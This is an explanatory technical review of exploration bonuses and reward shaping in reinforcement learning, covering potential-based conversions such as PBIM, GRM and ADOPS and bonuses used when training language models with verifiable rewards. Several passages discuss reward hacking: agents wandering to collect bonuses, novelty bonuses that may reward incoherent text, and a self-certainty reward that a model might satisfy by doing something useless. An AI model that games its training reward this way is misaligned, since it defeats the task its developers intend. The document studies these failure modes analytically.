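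Cho and Tran tested IRPO in nine sparse-reward environments, mostly mazes, with ten runs of each. IRPO reached the highest final performance in seven, and one or two other methods matched it in the other two. A recent variant of RND hardly improved on PPO in four of the environments and learned nothing in a task where a robot arm had to reach a target. IRPO took moderately more computing time than PPO, at 2.21 hours compared with 1.62 in one maze. But the intrinsic rewards were fixed maps that drew the agent towards distant places, so these results don't show how IRPO would work with a bonus that changes during training.

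### A different weight in every state

Nguyen and Nguyen keep the sum of the two rewards but let the bonus weight depend on the state. Their method, ACWI, trains a small network to choose a multiplier w(s) between 0.1 and 2, and the agent learns from

$$r_t + 0.001\,w(s_t)\,b^+_t$$

Here b⁺ is a curiosity bonus equal to the number of standard deviations by which the prediction error exceeds the current batch's average, or zero if the error is below average. The network adjusts w to raise the correlation between the weighted bonus and the task reward that the agent later collects. The agent should then receive a larger bonus for exploring states that tend to lead to task reward.

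The multiplier cannot fall below 0.1, so the bonus never disappears. Measuring errors against the batch average also keeps the bonus from fading as predictions improve, since some errors are always above average. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, b⁺ averages about 0.4 however small the errors become. But even at the largest multiplier, the average bonus is about 0.0008 per step, well below the 0.0101 that would change the optimal policy in the goal-or-wander example. Any protection against changing the optimal policy may therefore come from the factor of 0.001 rather than the learned multiplier.

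Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with five fixed weights and with PPO without a bonus on five MiniGrid tasks, with five runs of each. On four of the tasks, ACWI was the best method or among the best, and it learned faster and more steadily. Nguyen and Nguyen describe this as the benefit, rather than a better final policy. In DoorKey and a task with two doors, the multipliers fell towards 0.1 as the agent mastered the task.

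A correlation also doesn't show that exploring a state caused the later reward. States near the goal tend to come shortly before a reward whether or not the agent explores there, so the network could raise the bonus where the agent should simply finish the task.

On the fifth task, a large empty room with a single goal, ACWI had no clear advantage. Almost every attempt ended without reward, so there was no correlation to learn from and the multiplier stayed close to its starting value. In the sparsest tasks, the agent must find the reward before the network can learn where exploration helps.

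## Can a bonus be rewritten so that it leaves the optimum alone?

Researchers can convert almost any novelty bonus into a form that provably leaves the task-optimal policies unchanged, often by adding the bonus to the reward and later subtracting an equal discounted amount. This works well in small grid worlds, but on *Montezuma's Revenge* agents with such a bonus scored lower than agents with plain RND. A newer method alters the bonus only where it would reverse the agent's choice, and one version scored somewhat higher than RND.

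### Wider potentials, and a mistake

The 1999 theorem covers potentials that depend on the state alone. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended it to potentials that also depend on the action, so that a designer can recommend a move as well as a place:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

This lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s, a), which now differs between actions and can change their order. Suppose going right is worth 0.9 and going left 0.8, and the designer recommends right by giving it a potential of 0.5 and left a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 0.4 and 0.8, so an agent that takes the higher one goes left. To choose correctly, it must add the potentials back before comparing the actions.

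Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential can also change during training, as long as the formula uses the potential each state had when the agent was in it. The middle terms of the sum then still cancel. Lidayan and colleagues point out that this proof does not cover episodic tasks.

Three years later, Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the two extensions into an automatic conversion. A designer could supply advice as any reward function, and the agent would learn a potential from it. As Behboudian and colleagues describe the method, the agent learns Φ like a set of Q-values, but for the advice with its sign reversed:

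$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow \Phi(s,a) + \beta\,\big[-r_{\text{advice}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)\big]$$

Here β is a learning rate. Once Φ has converged, the bracketed term averages zero, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals, on average, the advice reward it was supposed to replace.

In the goal-or-wander example, suppose the advice adds a reward of 0.02 on every step, γ is 0.99 and the goal is 20 steps away. Φ converges to −2.00 for wandering and −0.36 for walking to the goal. The shaped values are 2.00 for wandering and 1.19 for walking to the goal, the same as with the unconverted bonus, so the agent still wanders.

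When they proposed PIES, Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that starting the potential at zero does not prevent this. In the example, correcting for the current potential restores the task values of 0 and 0.83, and therefore the right choice. The correction also removes the advice's influence on the decision, which may be why the corrected method no longer sped up learning.

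The original experiments did not reveal the mistake because the advice in them was good. In one, the agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and the advice rewarded moves to the right or down.

### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues call the corrected bonus from their DoorKey experiments Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). It starts from the observation that every bonus is already a difference of potentials. Let B_t be the discounted total of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then

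$$b_t = B_t - \gamma B_{t+1}$$

which is the potential-based form with Φ_t = −B_t. The agent can't know B_t in advance, but it doesn't need to, because it only ever receives b_t.

The trouble comes at the end of the episode. In an episode of N steps, shaping adds γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t to the return from step t onwards. No bonuses remain after the last step, so Φ_N is zero and the sum is B_t, which depends on what the agent does. PBIM instead sets the final potential to −B₀/γ^N, which makes the sum over the whole episode zero. The agent then receives its bonus as usual on every step but the last, where it receives

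$$b'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \frac{b_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

The formula divides each earlier bonus by γ once for every step since the agent received it, which exactly offsets the discounting. The last step's bonus cancels out, because the agent would gain and lose it at the same step.

An example episode has up to three steps, with γ = 0.9, and the first step earns a bonus of 1. The agent can then look at something new for a bonus of 0.5, look at something familiar for 0.1, or finish immediately. The table shows the intrinsic rewards that follow the first step and their discounted total at that point.

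| After the first step, the agent | Intrinsic rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| looks at something new, then finishes | 0.5, then −1.790 | −1.111 |
| looks at something familiar, then finishes | 0.1, then −1.346 | −1.111 |
| finishes immediately | −1.111 | −1.111 |

Whichever of the three courses the agent takes, the intrinsic return still to come is −1.111, which offsets the bonus it has already received. Only the task reward distinguishes the courses. In longer episodes, too, the intrinsic return still to come at each step offsets the bonus received so far, whatever the agent does next. The agent therefore gains no intrinsic return by prolonging the episode or cutting it short.

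The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later. If it did, the agent's current action could change how much reward is later subtracted to offset past bonuses. Count-based bonuses, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND all satisfy the assumption. Forbes and colleagues name empowerment as the main exception. It rewards an agent for being in states where its future actions strongly influence what happens.

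PBIM also requires episodes to end. In the goal-or-wander example without a time limit, an agent that wanders forever never reaches the final step, where PBIM would subtract its bonuses. With b = 0.02, wandering would still return 2.00, while going to the goal would return only 0.83 because the agent loses its bonuses on arrival. PBIM would therefore make the problem worse. With any time limit, no matter how long, wandering would return 0.

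Lidayan and colleagues object to the deduction for a different reason. If a bonus represents the value of information, deducting all of it at the end of an episode treats that information as worthless from then on, even though it is still useful in the next episode.

### Taking it back sooner

Dividing by γ so many times can make the deduction enormous. With γ = 0.99, the deduction for a bonus of 0.01 is 0.011 after 10 steps, but about 230 after 1,000 steps, which is about 23,000 times the original bonus.

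In a longer 2024 paper, Forbes and colleagues allow deductions at any time. Their Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) uses a matching function m(t, i), the share of the bonus from step i that the agent pays back at step t:

$$b'_t = b_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} \frac{m(t,i)\, b_i}{\gamma^{\,t-i}}$$

GRM must subtract each bonus in shares that add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and it can't subtract any share before the agent receives the bonus. Subtracting everything at the end gives PBIM. Subtracting each bonus on the step where the agent receives it cancels the bonus, which is safe but useless. Forbes and colleagues prove that, under their condition for preserving the optimum, every GRM reward can be written as potential-based shaping and vice versa.

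With a delay of one step, each reward is b_t − b_{t−1}/γ. The agent gains by moving from a familiar place to a novel one and loses by moving back, much as in ordinary potential-based shaping. But while the bonus stays constant, the agent receives a small penalty, which is 0.0101 per step for a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.99. A learner may therefore avoid regions where everything is new at first. Where everything is familiar, the bonus and the penalty are both close to zero. Subtracting the average bonus, as in the centred versions tested on DoorKey, weakens this avoidance but can make familiar regions too attractive.

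The guarantee is that a learner will eventually overcome such biases, but it doesn't specify how long this will take. Forbes and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the delay, though they found that ten steps worked most consistently in DoorKey.

### Potentials over the whole of training

Lidayan and colleagues let the potential φ depend on h, the agent's whole history, including all earlier episodes:

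$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\varphi(h_t) - \varphi(h_{t-1})$$

One of the two results they prove about such rewards concerns meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm searches for a good learning algorithm and scores each candidate by its task reward over its whole lifetime, including what it loses while exploring. Over a lifetime the shaping rewards telescope to a constant, so they can't change which learning algorithm is best. Conversely, for any extra reward without this form, there is some problem in which it makes the wrong learning algorithm look best.

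To test this, they used two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, in random order, and allowed ten pulls. If the first pull pays, there is still a 10% chance it came from the worse machine. When the outer algorithm received an extra reward equal to the number of pulls of whichever machine paid first, it settled on agents that stuck to that machine whatever happened next. When it received the discounted change in that number instead, it found good agents sooner than without shaping and still ended with the best strategy. Each condition had ten runs.

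The other result concerns ordinary training, where the question is whether the final policy is good. Suppose the agent starts an episode of N steps at training step t. If G is the task return, its return with shaping is

$$G - \varphi(h_t) + \gamma^N \varphi(h_{t+N})$$

The middle term is the same for every policy, but the last term gives more reward to policies that raise the potential more. For an arbitrary potential, this could favour a bad policy forever.

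Now suppose that φ has an upper limit and never decreases, such as the share of 1,000 places that the agent has ever visited. Once the agent has visited 990 of them, φ is 0.99 and can rise by at most 0.01. From then on, the amounts that any two policies gain from shaping can differ by at most 0.01, so the policy that is best with shaping earns at most 0.01 less task reward than the task-optimal policy.

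The general proof works in the same way, except that φ need not come close to its upper limit. Because φ is bounded and never falls, it must converge, so for any tolerance ε there is a point in training after which φ rises by less than ε. A policy that maximises the shaped return after that point is within ε of optimal for the task.

The theorem puts no limit on when that point comes, so it could come after training has ended. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the policy that maximises the shaped return. If an agent stops exploring after 500 places, its potential settles at 0.5, but it may never have seen the goal.

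Both conditions on the potential matter. In a finite world, the number of different states visited satisfies both. The sum of all count-based bonuses received so far never decreases, but it has no upper limit. For a single state, this sum reaches about 199 after 10,000 visits and keeps growing, since the sum of 1/√n from n = 1 to N is roughly 2√N.

The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. When φ has settled at 1 and γ is 0.99, every step gives a shaping reward of −0.01, so an agent could avoid some of these penalties by ending the episode early. Lidayan and colleagues fix this by adding all the remaining shaping rewards on the final step whenever an episode ends early.

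### Converting curiosity

Prediction error doesn't fit this theorem, because it rises when the agent looks at a noisy television and falls when the agent looks away. Lidayan and colleagues would split curiosity into two parts, one for unfamiliar places and one for improvements in the agent's predictions.

For unfamiliar places, they use an ordinary potential φ(s), the error of a frozen model on the current state, so the agent can't profit from staying or circling. For improvements in prediction, they measure how much more accurate the agent's model has become on a fixed set of test transitions. The potential is a smoothed record of the best accuracy so far:

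$$\bar\varphi(h_{t+1}) = \tfrac12\,\bar\varphi(h_t) + \tfrac12 \max\big(\bar\varphi(h_t),\ \text{accuracy}(h_{t+1})\big)$$

Watching static can't keep raising this record, even if some test transitions show the television. The agent's intrinsic reward is then the discounted change in the sum of the two potentials.

A frozen model and a fixed test set would eventually leave the agent with nothing new to pursue. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing both occasionally, but only between episodes. The accuracy record also needs enough episodes to settle before each replacement. If the replacements never stopped, the potential would never settle permanently, so the theorem would apply only between replacements.

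Their test of this conversion in the row of eight states is less convincing than it looks. They set the errors of the frozen model by hand, at 0 for the starting state, 1 for the next three and 3 for the last four. The task reward was at the far end of the row, so this part of the bonus guided the agent towards it. Distant states can reasonably be less familiar, but in a larger world many unfamiliar states would lie away from the reward. The accuracy part of the bonus also sped up learning on its own, which is better evidence for the method.

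Converting a bonus in this way requires someone to find a suitable potential by hand for each kind of bonus, whereas PBIM and GRM take the bonus as it is.

### Editing only the reversals

All the potential-based conversions so far make the total intrinsic return independent of the agent's choices, at least in the end. Preserving the optimum doesn't require this. A bonus that favours the action already best for the task does no harm, and making it neutral throws away useful guidance. In the extreme case, a bonus that copies the task reward leaves the optimum unchanged, but potential-based shaping can't reproduce it.

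In 2025 Forbes and colleagues introduced Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), which leaves the bonus alone unless it would reverse a preference. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus, as RND agents already do. For each action, ADOPS works out how far the action's total value falls short of the current policy's:

$$\Delta = (V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{bonus}}) - (Q_{\text{task}} + Q_{\text{bonus}})$$

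It then adds a correction to the bonus:

$$\text{correction} = \begin{cases} \min(0,\ \Delta - \epsilon) & \text{if } Q_{\text{task}} < V_{\text{task}} \\ \max(0,\ \Delta) & \text{if } Q_{\text{task}} \ge V_{\text{task}} \end{cases}$$

where ε is a tiny positive number. If an action is worse than the current policy for the task but looks better once the bonus counts, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse again. If an action is at least as good for the task but looks worse because of the bonus, ADOPS raises the bonus until the two are level.

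Suppose the agent currently chooses among four actions with equal probability. The policy's values are then the averages of the four actions' values: 0.80 for the task, 0.50 for the bonus and 1.30 in total.

| Action | Task value | Bonus value | Total | Correction | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | +0.20 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.65 | −0.35 − ε | just under 1.30 |
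| D | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The correction makes the agent move towards B, which is better for the task than what it does now, instead of towards C, which is worse. Unlike PBIM, ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end and allows the bonus to depend on future actions.

### Stable policies and accurate values

In the example, A is the best action for the task, but B still has the highest corrected total. The correction only guarantees that actions better than the current policy still score above it and worse actions still score below it. The proof needs a further assumption to extend this guarantee to the optimal policy.

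Suppose the agent now always takes B, and the bonus values stay the same. The policy's total is then 1.45. Action A is better for the task, so ADOPS raises A's total from 1.10 to 1.45. The two actions tie, and the agent has no reason to switch. But if it takes A even occasionally, its average task value rises above 0.85. B then counts as worse than the policy and A as better, so the corrected totals favour A. If the agent always takes A, B's total falls just below A's, and the agent has no reason to switch back.

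Forbes and colleagues call a policy like "always B" unstable and assume that training never settles on one. They consider this reasonable because any competent learner tries small variations on its policy. But in a game with many rooms, the better action may lead to a reward only after hundreds of correct steps, and a learner that rarely tries it won't notice the difference. Because of this assumption, the theorem doesn't cover a learner that gets trapped before it finds the optimum.

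The proof also uses the true values of the current policy, while a real agent has only a network's estimates. In the table, if the agent overestimates C's task value by 0.06, C appears better than the policy, keeps its full bonus and has the highest total, about 1.7. Forbes and colleagues extend the argument to estimated values by assuming that the estimates converge with bounded error, but a bounded error can still reverse a close comparison.

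An "ideal" version of ADOPS uses the values of a task-optimal policy instead, and its proof doesn't need the stability assumption. But an agent that knew those values wouldn't need a bonus.

Estimates are poorest early in training. Before an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* has found any reward, the true task value of nearly everything it does is close to zero, so which actions count as worse depends on errors in the estimates. The correction could then remove the bonus from the actions that would lead to the first key. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried a version called ADOPES, which multiplies the correction by a number that grows from 0 to 1 during training. The agent starts with the plain bonus, and the correction gets stronger as the estimates improve.

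### The comparison on *Montezuma's Revenge*

Forbes and colleagues added each conversion to the same learner, PPO with an RND bonus, and kept most settings from the original RND experiments. They also tested PIES by directly reducing the weight of the RND bonus on a schedule that reached zero halfway through training. They ran the plain RND agent 20 times.

| Method | Runs | Task score compared with plain RND |
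|---|---|---|
| PBIM, plain and centred | 1 each | no points at all |
| GRM with a one-step delay | 10 | lower, p = 0.031 |
| GRM with a one-step delay, centred | 10 | lower, p = 0.009 |
| PIES | 20 | lower, p = 0.059 |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher, no p-value given |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher, p = 0.038 |
| ADOPES with half the bonus weight | 20 | higher, no p-value given |

PBIM failed because it magnified the deductions. An episode could last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 for the bonus, the formula multiplies the earliest bonuses by more than 10^19. Forbes and colleagues observed final rewards of about that size. The agents' policies almost immediately settled on a single action, standing still. The researchers ran each version only once, but with a multiplier this large, further runs are unlikely to have gone better.

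GRM with a one-step delay avoids this problem, since it multiplies each bonus by only 1.01. Forbes and colleagues chose this delay after trying a wide range of delays, with one run each, and finding that shorter ones did better. GRM with this delay still scored below plain RND. The difference between the centred and uncentred versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

PIES started well, but its score dropped quickly as the bonus weight approached zero and never recovered. In the second half of training, the PIES agent learned from the task reward alone, so its objective had the correct optimum by definition. The RND agent kept a bonus that may have changed its optimum, and it ended with a higher average score. For these agents, removing the bonus seems to have lowered the score more than any distortion from keeping it. A slower schedule might have helped, but Forbes and colleagues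 report results for only one schedule.

All three versions of ADOPS clearly beat PIES, with p-values of 0.000064 or less. The evidence that they beat RND is weaker. Only ADOPES did so significantly (p = 0.038), and its result would not be significant after a simple correction for three comparisons, which would require a p-value below 0.017.

It is also unclear why ADOPES did better. Nobody knows the best policy for this game, so the scores can't show whether RND's bonus changed the optimum or whether ADOPES restored it. Besides offsetting bonuses that favor worse actions, the correction raises the bonus for actions that seem good for the task. This may strengthen a weak learning signal whether or not RND's bonus had changed the optimum.

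The bonus weight also mattered. Forbes and colleagues suspect that PIES did well early on because its falling weight passed through better values than the default of 1. The ADOPES agents that started with half the weight learned faster than the other agents, which supports this. A plain RND agent with half the weight would have been a useful comparison.

### How a cancelled bonus can still help

A bonus can speed up learning even when later deductions cancel it. An agent that could calculate all the consequences of its actions would ignore the bonus. A learning agent can't do that, so the bonus affects its behavior before it has learned about the deductions.

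With one-step Q-learning, for example, a deduction at the end of a 36-step episode first changes only the estimate for the last step. The next episode changes the estimate for the step before it, and the deduction takes about 36 episodes to affect the first move. Until then, the estimates for early moves towards new places stay high, and the agent has time to find the task reward. Forbes and colleagues describe this delay as a benefit of PBIM, because the bonus can guide the agent for a while before the agent learns to disregard it.

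Lidayan and colleagues' potentials work similarly. In the task with a hundred levers, the extra 0.9 for trying a new lever is followed by a loss of 0.1 on every later pull. Discounted at γ = 0.9, those losses add up to exactly 0.9. Because the gain comes first, the agent tends to try new levers first.

The timing of the deduction therefore matters. The agent may learn to ignore the bonus before finding the goal if the deduction comes too soon, but a late deduction may grow too large to learn from, and the agent may take a long time to unlearn its detours. At the strongest DoorKey setting, agents learned the task in about 1.2 million steps when each bonus was deducted after ten steps, compared with 6.1 million with the plain bonus. At the weakest setting, learning was slightly slower when the centred bonus was deducted at the end than when it was left in place (1.67 million steps against 1.46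 million).

ADOPS relies less on the agent not knowing the consequences of its actions. Even after the agent has learned them all, the bonus can keep steering it among actions that are better than the current policy, because ADOPS never subtracts that part of the bonus from later rewards.

### From the proof to the training code

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, compares twelve families of methods whose extra rewards change during training. It examines whether their guarantees still hold in modern training systems, which use replay buffers, learned value estimates and rescaled rewards. The proofs require exact cancellation, and each of these components can make it inexact.

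Clipping rewards, which is common on Atari, can easily make a safe bonus unsafe. In the three-step example, the agent receives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 and then a deduction of 1.790. If the training code limits every reward to between −1 and 1, the deduction shrinks to 1 and the agent keeps a discounted total of 0.64 for exploring, so the bonus can again change the optimal policy. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues divided the task reward by 1,000 instead of clipping it, because clipping can itself change the optimal policy.

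A replay buffer causes trouble when the potential changes during training. Suppose a state had a potential of 0.5 when the agent entered it early in training, and 0.1 when the agent left it in a much later episode. Before discounting, a learner that combines these two stored steps adds 0.5 for entering the state and subtracts only 0.1 for leaving it. With γ = 0.99, passing through the state seems to give a surplus of 0.396. The learner would remove this surplus if it recomputed the shaping reward from the current potential whenever it sampled a step, much as Whitney and colleagues recompute their bonuses from current counts.

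The framework also raises the question, unresolved in existing theory, of how fast an extra reward can change before it makes learning unstable. A potential that closely follows the agent's progress gives more relevant guidance, but the value estimates then have to keep up with a changing reward.

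## Does the same happen when language models are trained with exploration bonuses?

It can, but the results depend on whether the intrinsic reward is added to the reward for correct answers or replaces it. In most published experiments, adding an exploration bonus made language models more accurate, and the reported harm is mild. When a model's own confidence is used as the replacement, accuracy often rises at first and then collapses.

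### One reward at the end of a long text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its reasoning and a final answer to a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the answer. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each response is one episode. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this as a sparse-reward problem because the intermediate steps earn nothing.

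Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each response i an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets no correct answer in 92% of groups of eight responses.

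Language models have an easier start than an untrained Atari agent because they can already solve many problems. But their answers become too uniform during training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that a model trained with GRPO eventually solved fewer of the training problems than the original model when both had the same number of attempts. Training narrowed the range of answers even on problems the model had not yet solved.

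Researchers measure the effect of exploration bonuses on language models with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, which is also the expected task reward. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 55% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The first model has the higher pass@1, but its pass@256 is still 60%, while the second model's is almost 100%. A bonus that increases variety can therefore raise pass@256 while lowering the task reward.

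### Measuring novelty in text

Long responses, like screen images, almost never repeat exactly, so counting them doesn't work. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried sorting similar responses into groups and counting those, but most responses fell into the same or neighbouring groups. Researchers have built bonuses from several other measures:

- Entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to the advantage to encourage longer and deeper reasoning.
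- Perplexity, which is high when the model considered its own response unlikely. Dai and colleagues use this.
- The number of times the model has given the same final answer to the same problem. Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, so counting them is practical.
- The novelty of the model's internal representation of a response, which Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure.
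- The copying error of RND, which Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, compute for whole responses. Their method was first called i-MENTOR and is now called IMAGINE.

### A perplexity bonus in detail

For a response of T tokens, Dai and colleagues compute the average negative log-probability that the model π gave to each token o_t:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid \text{problem and earlier tokens})$$

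If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11. If it gave every token 0.7, B is 0.36. The model then learns from

$$r + \lambda\,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

where α scales the bonus and κ caps it at a fraction of the task reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, κ is 4, and λ and α are both 1. The total rewards are:

| Answer | Token probability 0.9 | Token probability 0.7 |
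|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.75 |

The bonus favours correct answers that the model considered unlikely and penalises confident mistakes the most. Every correct answer still receives a higher reward than every wrong one, so if the bonus were held fixed and the model could choose its response to each problem independently, the best choice would always be a correct answer.

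A real model uses one network for all problems, so improving on some may make it worse on others. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time and earns no bonus, while another is right 78% of the time and earns an average bonus of 0.1. Their total rewards are 0.60 and 0.66, so the less accurate policy scores higher on the mixed objective. The cap limits this effect but doesn't rule it out.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also give a small bonus a large effect. When every response in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in their bonuses. Halving the bonus weight λ then halves both these differences and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay almost the same. Even a tiny bonus can therefore strongly favour the wrong answers that the model was least sure of.

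Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters, using four schedules for λ. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Constant weight | 48.2% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% |
| High weight, then a sudden drop | 50.6% |

With a constant weight, the bonus did not improve average accuracy, and the policy's entropy kept fluctuating. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 85.1% with the bonus and 87.3% without it, but the bonus raised accuracy on two of the other three tests. Dai and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The results are consistent with the bonus biasing the policy for as long as it is applied, but a constantly changing bonus could also have kept training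 from settling without changing the optimal policy.

Removing the bonus helped here, whereas the PIES agent's score on *Montezuma's Revenge* fell as its bonus faded. This may be because a language model that already finds many correct answers can keep learning from the task reward alone. Dai and colleagues attribute the sudden drop's success to strong early exploration. GRPO's normalization may also contribute, because a gradually shrinking bonus can keep most of its influence on groups where all the task rewards are equal.

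Another benefit of the bonus was that the model remained less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. Under plain GRPO, it became about equally confident in both.

### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues added a bonus of 1/√N for an answer that the model had given N times to the same problem. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on MATH and on a harder set called DAPO, with three runs of each. The table shows average accuracy on separate test problems at the end of training.

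| Bonus | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 19.6% | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Count-based | 23.3% | 20.8% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Count-based, minus a constant | 22.8% | 24.2% | 39.1% | 41.9% |

The plain bonus helped both models solve more training problems, but it did not reliably improve test accuracy. The drops in Qwen's test accuracy were no larger than the variation between runs.

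Song and colleagues suggest that the bonus encourages too much repetition. Playing a slot machine again improves the estimate of how often it pays, but a single check settles whether a mathematical answer is correct. Even so, a wrong answer still earns a bonus of 0.2 the 25th time the model gives it. They hypothesise that returning to known wrong answers makes the model worse on new problems, but do not test this directly.

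Song and colleagues' improved version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus the first three times it appears and a negative one from the fifth time on. Subtracting the same amount from every response's reward does not change the expected update, so this step alone can't have corrected any change the bonus made to the optimal policy. It may have helped because the model learns from small samples. Song and colleagues also give no bonus when every answer in the group is correct, since a negative bonus would discourage the model from repeating a correct answer.

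Another safeguard prevents the model from attaching a rare answer to the same reasoning. During updates, the bonus affects the probabilities of the reasoning tokens but not those of the final answer.

### Novelty of whole responses

Tuyls and colleagues average the model's internal activity over a response to get a list of numbers h. For a group of k responses, the bonus of response i is

$$b_i = h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = cI + \sum_{j=1}^{k} h_j h_j^\top$$

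where c is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. The bonus lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the other responses have different representations. If n responses have the same representation, of length 1, and all the others are perpendicular to it, each of the n gets a bonus of 1/(n + c). Eight identical responses would get about 0.125 each, while a response unlike all the others would get almost 1. The comparison starts afresh with every batch, so the bonus doesn't fade as training continues.

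They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. With 80 attempts per problem, it solved as many as the GRPO model did with 256. Across their tests, the bonus slightly lowered performance when the model had only a few attempts.

The bonus may also reward nonsense. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the measure to pick varied responses from a large pool. This helped with most ways of generating the pool, but not when they made the model's word choices much more random. They suspect that incoherent responses look novel without being more likely to be correct. This conjecture concerns selecting responses, so it doesn't show that training with the bonus produces nonsense.

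Checking answers gives some protection, because nonsense rarely earns the task reward. Tuyls and colleagues leave open the question of how to limit reward hacking when encouraging exploration without such checks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) later included their bonus as an option for training on tasks whose answers a program can't verify.

Gao and colleagues found that applying RND simply, with a bonus for every token, severely reduced performance. Later passages of text appear only in long responses, so the copying network is trained on fewer long texts, which biases the bonus towards length. Gao and colleagues instead give one bonus per response, and only if the answer is wrong, so a model that has mastered a problem gets no further bonus for novelty on it.

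Gao and colleagues add the bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages. If one of five responses is correct, its advantage is 2 and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.5. The largest possible bonus at the start of training is 0.5, which would raise the advantage of the most novel wrong response to zero, so training would no longer discourage it. If all five are wrong, the bonus encourages the novel ones. Because novelty is rescaled within each batch, the largest bonus would stay at 0.5 however familiar the responses became, so they also reduce the bonus on a schedule.

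With Qwen2.5-3B, this method raised accuracy from 38.7% to 47.4% on Countdown-4, which requires combining four numbers to reach a target, and from 80.8% to 82.5% on grade-school word problems. Both results are averages of five runs. The reported 22% improvement on AIME 2024 amounts to solving 11 problems instead of 9.

Responses also became longer on average, which Gao and colleagues interpret as more complex reasoning. Length alone is weak evidence for this, because they also found that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones. Accuracy fell below its best level when they made the bonus too large or reduced it too slowly. But training with more than twice the usual bonus and a slower decay still gave higher accuracy than training without a bonus.

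### What the proofs cover

None of these results proves that a bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that their bonus shifts probability towards unfamiliar correct answers and away from confident mistakes, but their proof covers the effect of an update, not the final optimum.

Song and colleagues prove that exploration based on final answers can be efficient in a simplified model with m possible answers. Over T attempts, the total loss compared with always giving the best answer grows no faster than about √(mT log T). The proof assumes that once the learner has seen an answer, it can recognise every line of reasoning that leads to it. They also show that without such an assumption, the loss can depend on the number of lines of reasoning, which is much larger than the number of answers. Tuyls and colleagues and Gao and colleagues rely on experiments.

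Potential-based shaping would preserve the optimal policy in ordinary GRPO, but it would have no effect on training. Without discounting, and with a potential of zero at the end, the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every response to a problem. GRPO computes a single advantage for each response after subtracting the group's average reward, so the shaping would cancel out.

### Rewarding confidence instead of correct answers

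A different group of methods removes the task reward altogether. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for its "self-certainty":

$$u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \text{problem and earlier tokens})\big)$$

Here U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero if the model does the same and grows as the model concentrates probability on a few tokens. This is nearly the opposite of a curiosity bonus. The risk is similar to that of the blank wall, since the model may become certain most easily by doing something useless.

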